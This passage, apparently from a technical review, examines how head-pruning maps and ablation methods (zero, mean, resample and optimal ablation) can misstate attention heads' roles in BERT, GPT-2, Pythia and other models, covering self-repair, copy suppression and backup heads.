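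The tasks also differ, because translating into Russian requires correct agreement between words, while a model can do fairly well on some GLUE tasks by using shortcuts. Kovaleva and colleagues found that their STS-B and RTE models relied on the same two heads, in the second and fourth layers, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences. Matching words is a recognisable function and a sensible way to judge whether two sentences are similar, but it requires little grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues found no comparable interpretation of the important heads for other tasks.

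Training during pruning may also make functions easier to recognise, because the few remaining heads have to take over the most useful work. Training only the gates, with the translation encoder frozen, would test this. Applying the parser test to BERT's surviving heads would show how much of the disagreement comes from the criteria.

### Whether attention patterns are a fair guide to function

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on or whether later layers use it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) adds that people can manipulate explanations that rely on attention patterns.

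Kovaleva and colleagues compared heads' attention patterns with the effects of disabling them. In pre-trained BERT, they found two heads that tended to link words with related roles in an event, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head alone in the fine-tuned models didn't lower accuracy on any GLUE task, and they concluded that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this information. This conclusion is too strong because the two heads may be interchangeable, like A and B in the toy model. Disabling both together would have been a better test.

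Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, of 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. In many language models, some heads put most of their attention on the first token, which carries little meaning. Researchers call this an *attention sink* and often treat such heads as idle. To test that assumption, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified suspected idle heads separately for each input, set their outputs to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

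Choosing heads by their attention to the first token made it possible to switch off an average of 4.6% while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of 11 other scores for each model raised this to 12.2%. Picking the best of 11 gives the alternatives an advantage, but one of them, the length of the head's output vector relative to the average in its layer, ranked among the top three scores for 13 of the 14 models.

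A head's output depends on the vectors it reads as well as on its attention weights. A head that attends to the first token contributes almost nothing if that token's vector is near zero, but can contribute a lot otherwise. A head can also spread its attention over many words and still produce almost no output. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, only 1.5% of heads could be spared when chosen by first-token attention, compared with 19.5% when chosen by the best alternative method.

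*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how easily a picture can suggest too much. In Gemma-3-4B, most heads attend mainly to the first token or to the token they are updating. The paper suggests that a head attending only to its own token is redundant because it adds no new context. But such a head still multiplies the token's vector by its own weights, so it can change what later layers receive. (This kind of diagonal pattern is also different from attention to a neighbouring word, which was common among the most important heads in the translation model.)

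Attention patterns still provide some evidence of what heads do. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), the heads that respond most to an added vector describing the task attend less to the first token than randomly chosen heads do, and more to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This is a difference between group averages, so it doesn't show what any single head does.

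### Whether related tasks keep the same heads

QQP and MRPC are both paraphrase tasks, but they share 52 to 55 surviving heads, no more than QQP and MNLI do. Prasanna and colleagues also report that MRPC has more in common with MNLI than with QQP. If the heads that survive pruning reflected what a task requires, the two paraphrase tasks should share more of them than two unrelated tasks do.

An average of 71 heads survive, and two random sets of that size would share about $71^2/144 \approx 35$, with a standard deviation of about 3. An overlap of 52 or more would therefore be far more than expected by chance. But the expected overlap depends heavily on how many heads each task keeps. Two random sets of 88 would share about 54, so an overlap of 52 would be no more than expected by chance.

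If there is a real excess, it could have causes other than the tasks. Every model starts from the same pre-trained weights, and some heads survive for most tasks, which suggests that they are useful for processing almost any text. Normalising the scores within each layer may also protect the same heads from pruning every time. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that tasks could share shortcuts, or patterns that depend on combinations of components.

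Differences in mask size could also hide a real similarity between the paraphrase tasks. The 90% rule is more lenient for MRPC than for MNLI, so the MRPC mask may keep fewer heads. Suppose the masks keep 88 heads for QQP, 75 for MRPC and 95 for MNLI. By chance, the QQP mask would share about 46 heads with the MRPC mask and 58 with the MNLI mask. If it shared 53 with each, the overlap would be above chance for the two paraphrase tasks and below chance for QQP and MNLI. The equal overlaps are therefore weak evidence that task type makes no difference.

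Tasks seem to share more of their top heads in OPT-66B, which Bansal and colleagues prompted instead of fine-tuning. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, a reading task, had a 71% overlap with the top 30% for COPA and a 76% overlap with the top 30% for Winogrande, both common-sense tasks. The overlap expected by chance is 30%.

However, the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.13 for each of these pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the large overlaps, which would give a rank correlation of about 0.4 if the order of the heads were otherwise random. For the correlation to be as low as 0.13, the tasks would have to rank heads in partly opposite orders inside or outside the top group.

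Pruning is a more practical way to measure how much the tasks share. Removing heads in ReCoRD's order barely changed accuracy on COPA or Winogrande until half the heads were gone, but accuracy had fallen sharply by 70%. An order averaged over all 14 tasks worked nearly as well as the task's own order on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems not included in the average, but less well on LAMBADA, the last-word test. Many heads are therefore unimportant for all these tasks, while which of the remaining heads matter depends more on the task.

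### Induction heads in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the important heads had a function known from earlier work. An *induction head*, like the heads Xu looked for in Pythia 1B, continues repeated patterns. It attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (*prefix matching*) and makes the model more likely to predict that token next (*copying*).

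Bansal and colleagues measured prefix matching by repeating random sequences of tokens four times and recording how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. They measured copying by running random sequences through each head alone and checking whether its output favoured the token it attended to most. Only a small set of heads, in the upper half of the model, scored highly on prefix matching, while many more scored highly on copying.

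Bansal and colleagues then removed heads from least to most important and added up the scores of those that remained. After they removed 20% of the heads, more of the prefix-matching total remained than the roughly 80% expected if importance had nothing to do with induction. That total fell steeply only after 40% of the heads were gone. The copying total fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads can copy. They conclude that induction heads overlap with the important heads to varying degrees, depending on the task.

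Such an overlap doesn't show that the model needs these heads *because* they perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for another explanation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find these, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, $\bar a$, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

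$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\, a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction with effects that came from heads with both properties. This may explain the overlap in OPT-66B, though they didn't test that model.

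However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because a function-vector score already measures a head's effect on the answer, whereas an induction score only describes its attention. This makes it less surprising that the function-vector score predicts the damage from removing a head, even though Yin and Steinhardt scored and tested heads on different tasks. The function-vector label also shows which heads carry information about the task, but not how they compute it.

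The result also depends on the measure. Some researchers define in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that the measure can give odd results. In small models without MLPs, removing most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, probably because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction and so had more to gain from the context.

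### Heads that matter for one ability

Recent studies of large models often group heads by the ability that suffers when they are removed. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They removed many random subsets of heads and measured accuracy each time, then fitted the equation

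$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \epsilon$$

where $y$ lists the accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, each row of $\Phi$ marks the heads removed in one run, and $x$ holds the estimated effect of each head. The fitting method sets most entries of $x$ to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter much.

The equation treats interactions between heads as noise, but removing random subsets can still reveal interchangeable heads that single removals miss. In the toy model, removing A alone does not reduce accuracy. If every run removes each head with a probability of one half, accuracy averages 62.5% when A is removed and 75% when it is kept, because some runs remove B too. The effect would be −12.5 points each for A and B, and −37.5 for C.

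Bair and colleagues found that switching off five heads lowered performance on the target ability by up to 60% and left performance on unrelated tasks largely intact. The heads they identified using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were also important on a separate arithmetic test. This is better evidence that related tasks share heads than anything in the BERT maps. Bair and colleagues also found "universal" heads whose removal damaged many abilities at once.

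The task-specific heads were necessary, but keeping only those heads gave poor results, so they were not sufficient. Calling them "mathematics heads" is also much less specific than calling a head syntactic, because it describes only what fails when they are removed. A head could be necessary for mathematics because it reads numbers, tracks steps or formats the answer.

Other studies start with narrower functions. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) links heads to eight functions involved in reasoning and tests them by masking. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 7% of heads had an importance score above 0.001 for these functions. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that masking the heads linked to a function, such as recalling facts about an image, harmed that function significantly more than masking heads linked to a different one. This is evidence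 that the labels distinguish between functions rather than just picking out heads that matter for everything.

A head can also have a clear function without being necessary. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help Pythia models work out which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. When the word's position or part of speech changed, these heads behaved more consistently in the 410-million-parameter model than in the 14-million-parameter one. Yet removing them from the larger model had only about one-thirtieth as much effect on how well it matched human judgements of meaning. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and the paper suggests that several of them may do overlapping work. A pruning map could therefore omit a head in the larger model even though its function is easier to recognise than its counterpart's in the smaller one.

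## How the method of removal and the model's own compensation distort scores

Removing a component and measuring the drop in performance can overstate how much the model depends on it, because whatever replaces the component's output may itself disrupt the model. It can also understate that dependence, because later components behave differently after the removal and may partly compensate for it. Gradient scores can have both problems, since they estimate the effect of the same removal.

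### What goes in a component's place

A head or MLP has no "off" value, so researchers have to replace its output with another vector, a step they call *ablation*. There are four common choices:

| Method | What replaces the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | The component's output on another input, chosen at random |
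| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage |

Michel et al. and Prasanna et al. replaced the outputs of removed components with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a trained model. If a head's output is always far from zero, setting it to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

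*Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output into its average $\mu$ and a part $\delta(x)$ that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In the toy model with heads A, B and C, head C contributes −2 to every review, so its output is all average. A contributes 2 if the review contains "good" and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing one head at a time gives these accuracies:

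| Replacement | Accuracy with C replaced | Accuracy with A replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 100% |
| Mean | 100% | 100% |
| Resample | 100% | 75% |

Head C looks vital under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. The model needs the −2, so one can't simply delete C, but C carries no information about the review, so a fixed number could replace it.

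Resampling affects A for another reason. On half of the negative reviews, A's replacement value comes from a positive review and wrongly signals that the word "good" is in the review. Zero ablation is therefore not always the most damaging method.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may conflict with information from other components.

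To measure deletion alone, they look for the best the model could do without the component's information. They consider only *total* ablations, in which the replacement value does not depend on the current input. Let $M_{c \to a}$ be the model with component $c$'s output fixed at $a$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ measure how far its predictions are from those of the intact model $M$. The optimal constant is

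$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_{c \to a}(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacement with the optimal constant, $a^*$. If a method draws its replacement value $A$ at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is the average of $g(A)$ over the draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which $A$ is always the same. Any loss they cause beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either.

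Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task called *indirect object identification*. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zeros rather than from the lost information.

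The ranking of the components changed too, which matters more for pruning. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which disturbs little except the names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

However, optimal ablation needs a separate round of gradient descent for each component. It also doesn't show the effect of deleting the component outright. In the toy model, it would give C a score of zero, although the model fails without C's −2.

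### How much the choice changes a map

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, found that how much of GPT-2 Small they could prune depended greatly on what they used to replace an ablated component's output. They ablated one component at a time, from the last layer to the first, and permanently removed each one whose ablation changed the model's predictions by less than a set threshold.

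On a task that asks for the last letter of a three-letter acronym, zero ablation kept more components than mean ablation at the same threshold. Zero ablation could cut the model's size by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed, and its results varied more between runs. Mean ablation cut the size by 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving only two heads and all the MLPs. Another pruned model, 66% smaller than the original, kept three heads and six MLPs and scored 83.6%. A map made with zero ablation would have marked as necessary many components that a constant could replace.

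The choice between zeros and means matters much less in some cases. When Bair and colleagues switched off the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. They had found those heads by zero ablation, which may favour heads that zeros affect strongly. Still, the small difference suggests that most of the damage came from losing information that varies with the problem.

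The choice of replacement output matters more when all but a few components are replaced than when only those few are. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a method for finding the components behind a particular prediction. Removing those components gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. But when the method kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled outputs. Zeros preserved it more often partly because they also remove components that push against the model's answer.

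The BERT maps come from a test of this second kind, in which a subnetwork is good if it still works with everything else set to zero. Its score may therefore be partly due to removing components that pushed the model away from the right answer. A high score is good evidence that the subnetwork works by itself, but weaker evidence that it produced the full model's answers.

### Direct and total effects

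Understatement is easiest to see by separating two effects. The *total effect* of removing a component is the change in the model's output when all later components are free to respond. The *direct effect* counts only the loss of the component's own contribution to the final sum, with every other component's output held fixed. (The direct score $D_c$, despite its name, measures a total effect.)

Let $m$ be the logit of the correct next token, which is its raw score before the softmax, and let $a_i$ be component $i$'s contribution to it. If the final normalisation stays the same, then

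$$\underbrace{\Delta m}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{\Delta a_c}_{\text{direct effect}} + \sum_{i \text{ after } c} \Delta a_i$$

*Self-repair* happens when the last term offsets part of the direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later changes have made up for the other 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer or MLP at a time with its output on other prompts. Total effects were usually smaller than direct ones. McGrath and colleagues had expected them to be at least as large, because removing a component can also disrupt the components after it.

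*The Hydra Effect* describes two ways a model compensated when one attention layer was ablated. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the most likely token also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, because it trains a model to cope with missing parts. But Chinchilla 7B self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. McGrath and colleagues found the effect while trying to automate repeated ablations, which is essentially what a pruning loop does. They warn that ranking components by total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact model works.

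### Self-repair after the loss of one head

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and tested most of their models on a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

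Part of the repair needs no response from any other head or MLP. Before producing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a helpful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no heads or MLPs after it, the change in the logit is

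$$\Delta m = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)m + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta a_c$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

The replacement value also affects this rescaling. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most, and the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens with resampling, 99% with mean values and 100% with zeros. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate a head's importance through spoofing while hiding some of it through rescaling. BERT-base normalises after every addition, 24 times in all, so similar rescaling could happen throughout the model.

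Much of the remaining repair comes from individual neurons, the internal units of the MLPs. These neurons cancelled part of the head's contribution when it was present, and cancelled less after it was removed. A few neurons accounted for much of this repair on any one token, but they differed from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

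Rushing and Nanda think this repair does limited harm to searches for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after partial repair. This argument is weaker for the BERT maps, where many scores are nearly tied and modest repair could decide whether a head is kept.

### When one head suppresses another

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced some self-repair to particular heads. They studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small (L10H7). Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this *copy suppression* explains 77% of what the head does on ordinary text.

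In the task about Mary and John, three *name mover* heads copy "Mary" to the output. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, then lower the logit of "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, these two heads had less to suppress, and they accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. Much of the rest came from *backup heads*, which attend more to the name and copy it when the name movers are gone.

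Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of how suppression affects scores. An early component P adds 1 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later component N takes away 0.7 of whatever P adds. With a mask variable on each, their joint contribution is $\xi_P - 0.7\,\xi_P\,\xi_N$. If we apply the gradient score to this logit instead of the loss, we get:

| Components present | Joint contribution | Score of P | Score of N |
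|---|---|---|---|
| P and N | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P only | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| N only | 0 | – | 0 |

N scores higher than P while both are present, although only P supplies the answer. A loop that removes the lowest-scoring component first would delete P and leave N with no function. Re-scoring would then show that N is useless, but the loop would not restore P.

The low score for P is accurate, since removing P reduces this model's performance by only 0.3. But that small drop doesn't mean P contributes little to the answer.

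### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were already counteracting it, as N does, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting. On their account, ablation doesn't activate any compensating mechanism, although the word "repair" suggests that the model detects a loss and responds to it.

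They tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' values in steps and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$, a part of a head or MLP:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

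Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the neurons have the values they would have for the opposite statement. The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those the slope was negative, so they counteracted the signal. Lines fitted at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 also predicted the results halfway between these values fairly well, whereas a backup that stays idle until a signal disappears would not produce a straight line.

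Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Zero ablation sets both values to 0, which makes the true statement look false and the false one look even more false. On the same scale, $\lambda$ is −2 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. Replacing both values with their mean, 2, would remove the difference between the two statements at this neuron.

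Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other units. They also found the same response in the models before instruction tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create it. Their setup is still quite different from BERT fine-tuned on a GLUE task.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as dormant. But their measurements at least partly fit the idea of a standing response, because the eight known backups together contributed 0.57 logits before the name movers were removed and 1.68 afterwards. On either account, a score from the intact model can be a poor guide to what happens after other heads are removed.

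### What this does to a pruning map

The name movers and their backups show how large the error can be. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the effect of removing each head separately and adding up the results.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether scores could identify the backups. They measured this with AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Removing one head at a time from the full model gave an AUC of 0.60, little better than the 0.50 expected by chance. The best gradient method applied to the full model reached 0.67. When they removed the name movers and ranked the other heads by how much their effects grew, the AUC rose to 0.94.

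This requires knowing which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues tried other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC was only 0.40. The method also worked less well beyond this example. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair the head did.

A pruning loop that re-scores after each round uses the same idea, so it should catch some backups, but the BERT loop removes about 14 heads before it computes new scores. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, like BERT-base, and only 11 of them are name movers or their backups. If self-repair kept all 11 scores low, the same loop could remove all 11 heads in one round.

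Re-scoring also makes the map depend on the order of removal. Take P and N again, and suppose a loop removes a component whenever doing so lowers the correct logit by less than 0.5. Going from the first layer to the last, it removes P, which lowers the logit by 0.3, and then N, which does not lower it further. Going from last to first, it removes N, which raises the logit, and then keeps P because removing it would now lower the logit by 1.0. The first map contains neither component and the second contains P, although the model is the same.

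García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned from last to first, and they give this order as one reason their maps missed known heads. On average, their pruned models kept between 20% and 57% of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They also note that some of the missing heads contribute very little and that the earlier studies used different kinds of ablation.

Re-scoring still seems to be worth the extra computation. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), removing a quarter of a model's layers generally worked better when the layers were re-scored after each removal than when they were ranked once. The single ranking was slightly better on two test sets, possibly because the training and test examples differed. The analysis in *HydraHead* (2026) relies on groups of heads instead of exact ranks, because backups make the ranks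 of individual heads noisy.

### Why compression can tolerate these errors

Someone who only wants a smaller model can reasonably ignore most of this. Any compensation still happens whenever the pruned model runs, so what matters is how well that model performs. A head that only adds a constant isn't a problem either, because it can be replaced with a stored vector, as García-Carrasco and colleagues do, which takes up far less space than the head's weights.

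But compensation that protects a small model may not protect a larger one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models on the task about Mary and John. In each model, they zeroed heads that retrieve the right name until they had removed a similar direct contribution, and then measured how far the gap between the two names' logits fell:

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the gap | Share made up |
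|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the gap grew. The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest made up only a third of it. One reason is that copy suppression was weaker in the larger models, so reducing it recovered less. It took away about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

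Gupta and colleagues also pruned half of each model's heads. When they chose random masks that happened to remove many of the most important retrieval heads, the larger models again repaired less. Ordinary random masks produced no steady trend with model size. The tests covered only one narrow task and always spared the copy-suppression heads, which real pruning might not do. Even so, a pruning level that is safe for a small model needs testing again on a larger one.

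## Tests on models whose working is already known

The strongest check on a pruning map is to prune a model that researchers already understand. If they know which heads the model uses for its task, they can see whether those heads appear on the map and whether they still do the same job after pruning. Nobody understands a BERT model fine-tuned on a GLUE task that well, so these tests use other models.

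### The names task in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small's handling of indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John, is one of the best-understood cases. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Heads called name movers copy a name to the output. Some early heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer the name movers away from it. The 26 also include backup name movers and heads that suppress the answer.

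Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in twelve ways and examined what happened to these heads. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the heads or the MLPs' neurons, choosing them at random or by magnitude. For magnitude, they measured the size of a head's query weights or of a neuron's input weights. They did not retrain the model, and tested each version on 300 sentences. The table compares five of the twelve pruned versions with the intact model:

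| Removed from GPT-2 | Accuracy on the names | Name movers' contribution | Perplexity on simple stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 100% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 51.4% | 9.2% | 23.4 |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | 45.7% | 0% | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −8.9% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | −8.5% | 102.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 17.7% | −30.8% | 74.6 |

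Guessing between the two names would be right 50% of the time. The heads that write the answer tend to have small query weights, so pruning half the heads by magnitude removed the name movers and their backups, which this task requires. Yet magnitude pruning best preserved the model's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity less than any of the other three methods at every pruning level.

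### All 26 heads in place, but the wrong name

Magnitude pruning of 30% of the neurons left all 26 heads in place with their weights unchanged, but the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 82% of the sentences. The name movers' contribution to the right name's logit minus the wrong name's fell from 3.58 in the intact model to −1.10 in the pruned one. They still copied a name, but usually the wrong one. The strongest, head 9 of layer 9, gave 60% of its attention to the wrong name and 12% to the right one.

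Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the heads went wrong because their input lacked the information about names and positions that the MLPs write into the residual stream. They think that without this information, the name movers attend to the wrong tokens. Random head pruning also made the name movers' contribution negative, which fits this explanation because it removes some of the early heads that guide the name movers.

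A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break down and rebuild the intact model's internal vectors, gave mixed evidence on how unusual the pruned model's vectors were. After pruning, its error rose from 0.44 to 155.87 in layer 1 but fell slightly in layer 6, from 0.80 to 0.67. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the damage in layer 1 may not be what disrupted them.

The model with the reversed name movers has better perplexity than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random, although it does much worse on the names, so perplexity would not have revealed the problem. A list of surviving heads would not have revealed it either, because the list would be the same as for the intact model, and a surviving head may no longer do its old job.

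This matters for the BERT maps because the pruning loop removes MLPs along with heads, which changes the inputs to the remaining heads. The loop's 90% rule would have rejected this GPT-2 model immediately, so a good subnetwork can't have failed this badly. But individual heads in it could still have changed roles, as long as the answers mostly stayed the same. Checking this would require measuring each head's contribution again after pruning.

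Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested the twelve models on a task that relies mainly on MLPs. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model has to continue with a number above 32. The intact model's accuracy was 94.0%. Removing 30% of the heads by magnitude lowered it to 66.1%, while removing 30% of the MLP neurons the same way lowered it to 0.2%. Whether heads or MLP neurons matter more therefore depends on the task, even within one model.

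The study covers only one small pre-trained model, two narrow tasks and one seed, and Xu's experiments with Pythia showed how misleading a single random draw can be. It also doesn't show whether pruning by gradient scores would have kept the name-mover heads.

The paper is inconsistent about which neurons magnitude pruning removed. According to its description of the method, the smallest were removed, but its explanation of the results depends on the largest having been removed. If the smallest were removed, the explanation needs revising. If the largest were removed, the procedure was the reverse of ordinary magnitude pruning, and severe damage is less surprising. The measurements of what the surviving heads did are informative in either case.

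### What bracket matching proves

Researchers worked out GPT-2's circuit by experiment, but for some simpler problems they can prove which solutions are possible. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* does this for a bounded Dyck language, which consists of strings of correctly matched brackets of several types, nested up to a fixed depth. The model reads part of a string and predicts the next bracket. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket that can follow is ")".

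One might expect a head that looks for the most recent bracket still open, but a two-layer transformer doesn't need one. Suppose the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and let $u(b)$ be the vector that bracket $b$ adds to the second layer's attention output before normalisation. To predict as well as possible for strings of every length, the model must satisfy a *balance condition*:

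$$u(\text{opening bracket}) + u(\text{matching closing bracket}) = 0$$

To see why, suppose the sum were some other vector $s$. Inserting $k$ extra copies of a matched pair doesn't change which bracket has to be closed next. But if $v$ is the contribution of the rest of the string, the normalised output becomes

$$\frac{v + ks}{\lVert v + ks \rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert} \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

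With enough extra pairs, all trace of $v$ disappears, including the type of the bracket still open. The model can then no longer predict correctly, so $s$ must be zero.

Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including uniform attention, which weights every token equally. With uniform attention on "([]", the contributions of the two square brackets cancel, leaving only that of "(". Models with attention fixed at uniform reached over 99% accuracy. A head can therefore do what the task needs even when its attention pattern gives no information about the task.

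Ordinary training didn't favour the intuitive pattern either. The paper compares models trained from 40 random initialisations by the squared distance between their attention patterns on one string. All the models were at least 97% accurate, but the average distance was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the first layer was fixed, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore depended on the first layer being free to change its output.

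Another theorem in the paper applies to any transformer with $L$ layers whose weights are not too large. With high probability, a much wider transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights can be made to imitate it closely by deleting individual weights. After this pruning, half of the wider network's layers do the computation, and the other half pass their input on unchanged or nearly unchanged. These idle layers can be anywhere in the network.

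It follows that one can choose any weight matrix in the random network and prune the network in two ways that leave that matrix identical but make the whole network compute different functions. Inspecting that matrix alone can't distinguish the two pruned networks. The result shows that such prunings are possible, not what pruning usually finds, and it concerns single weights in a random network. It doesn't rule out learning something from a mask over all the components of a trained model, but it is a reason not to infer an algorithm from one surviving part.

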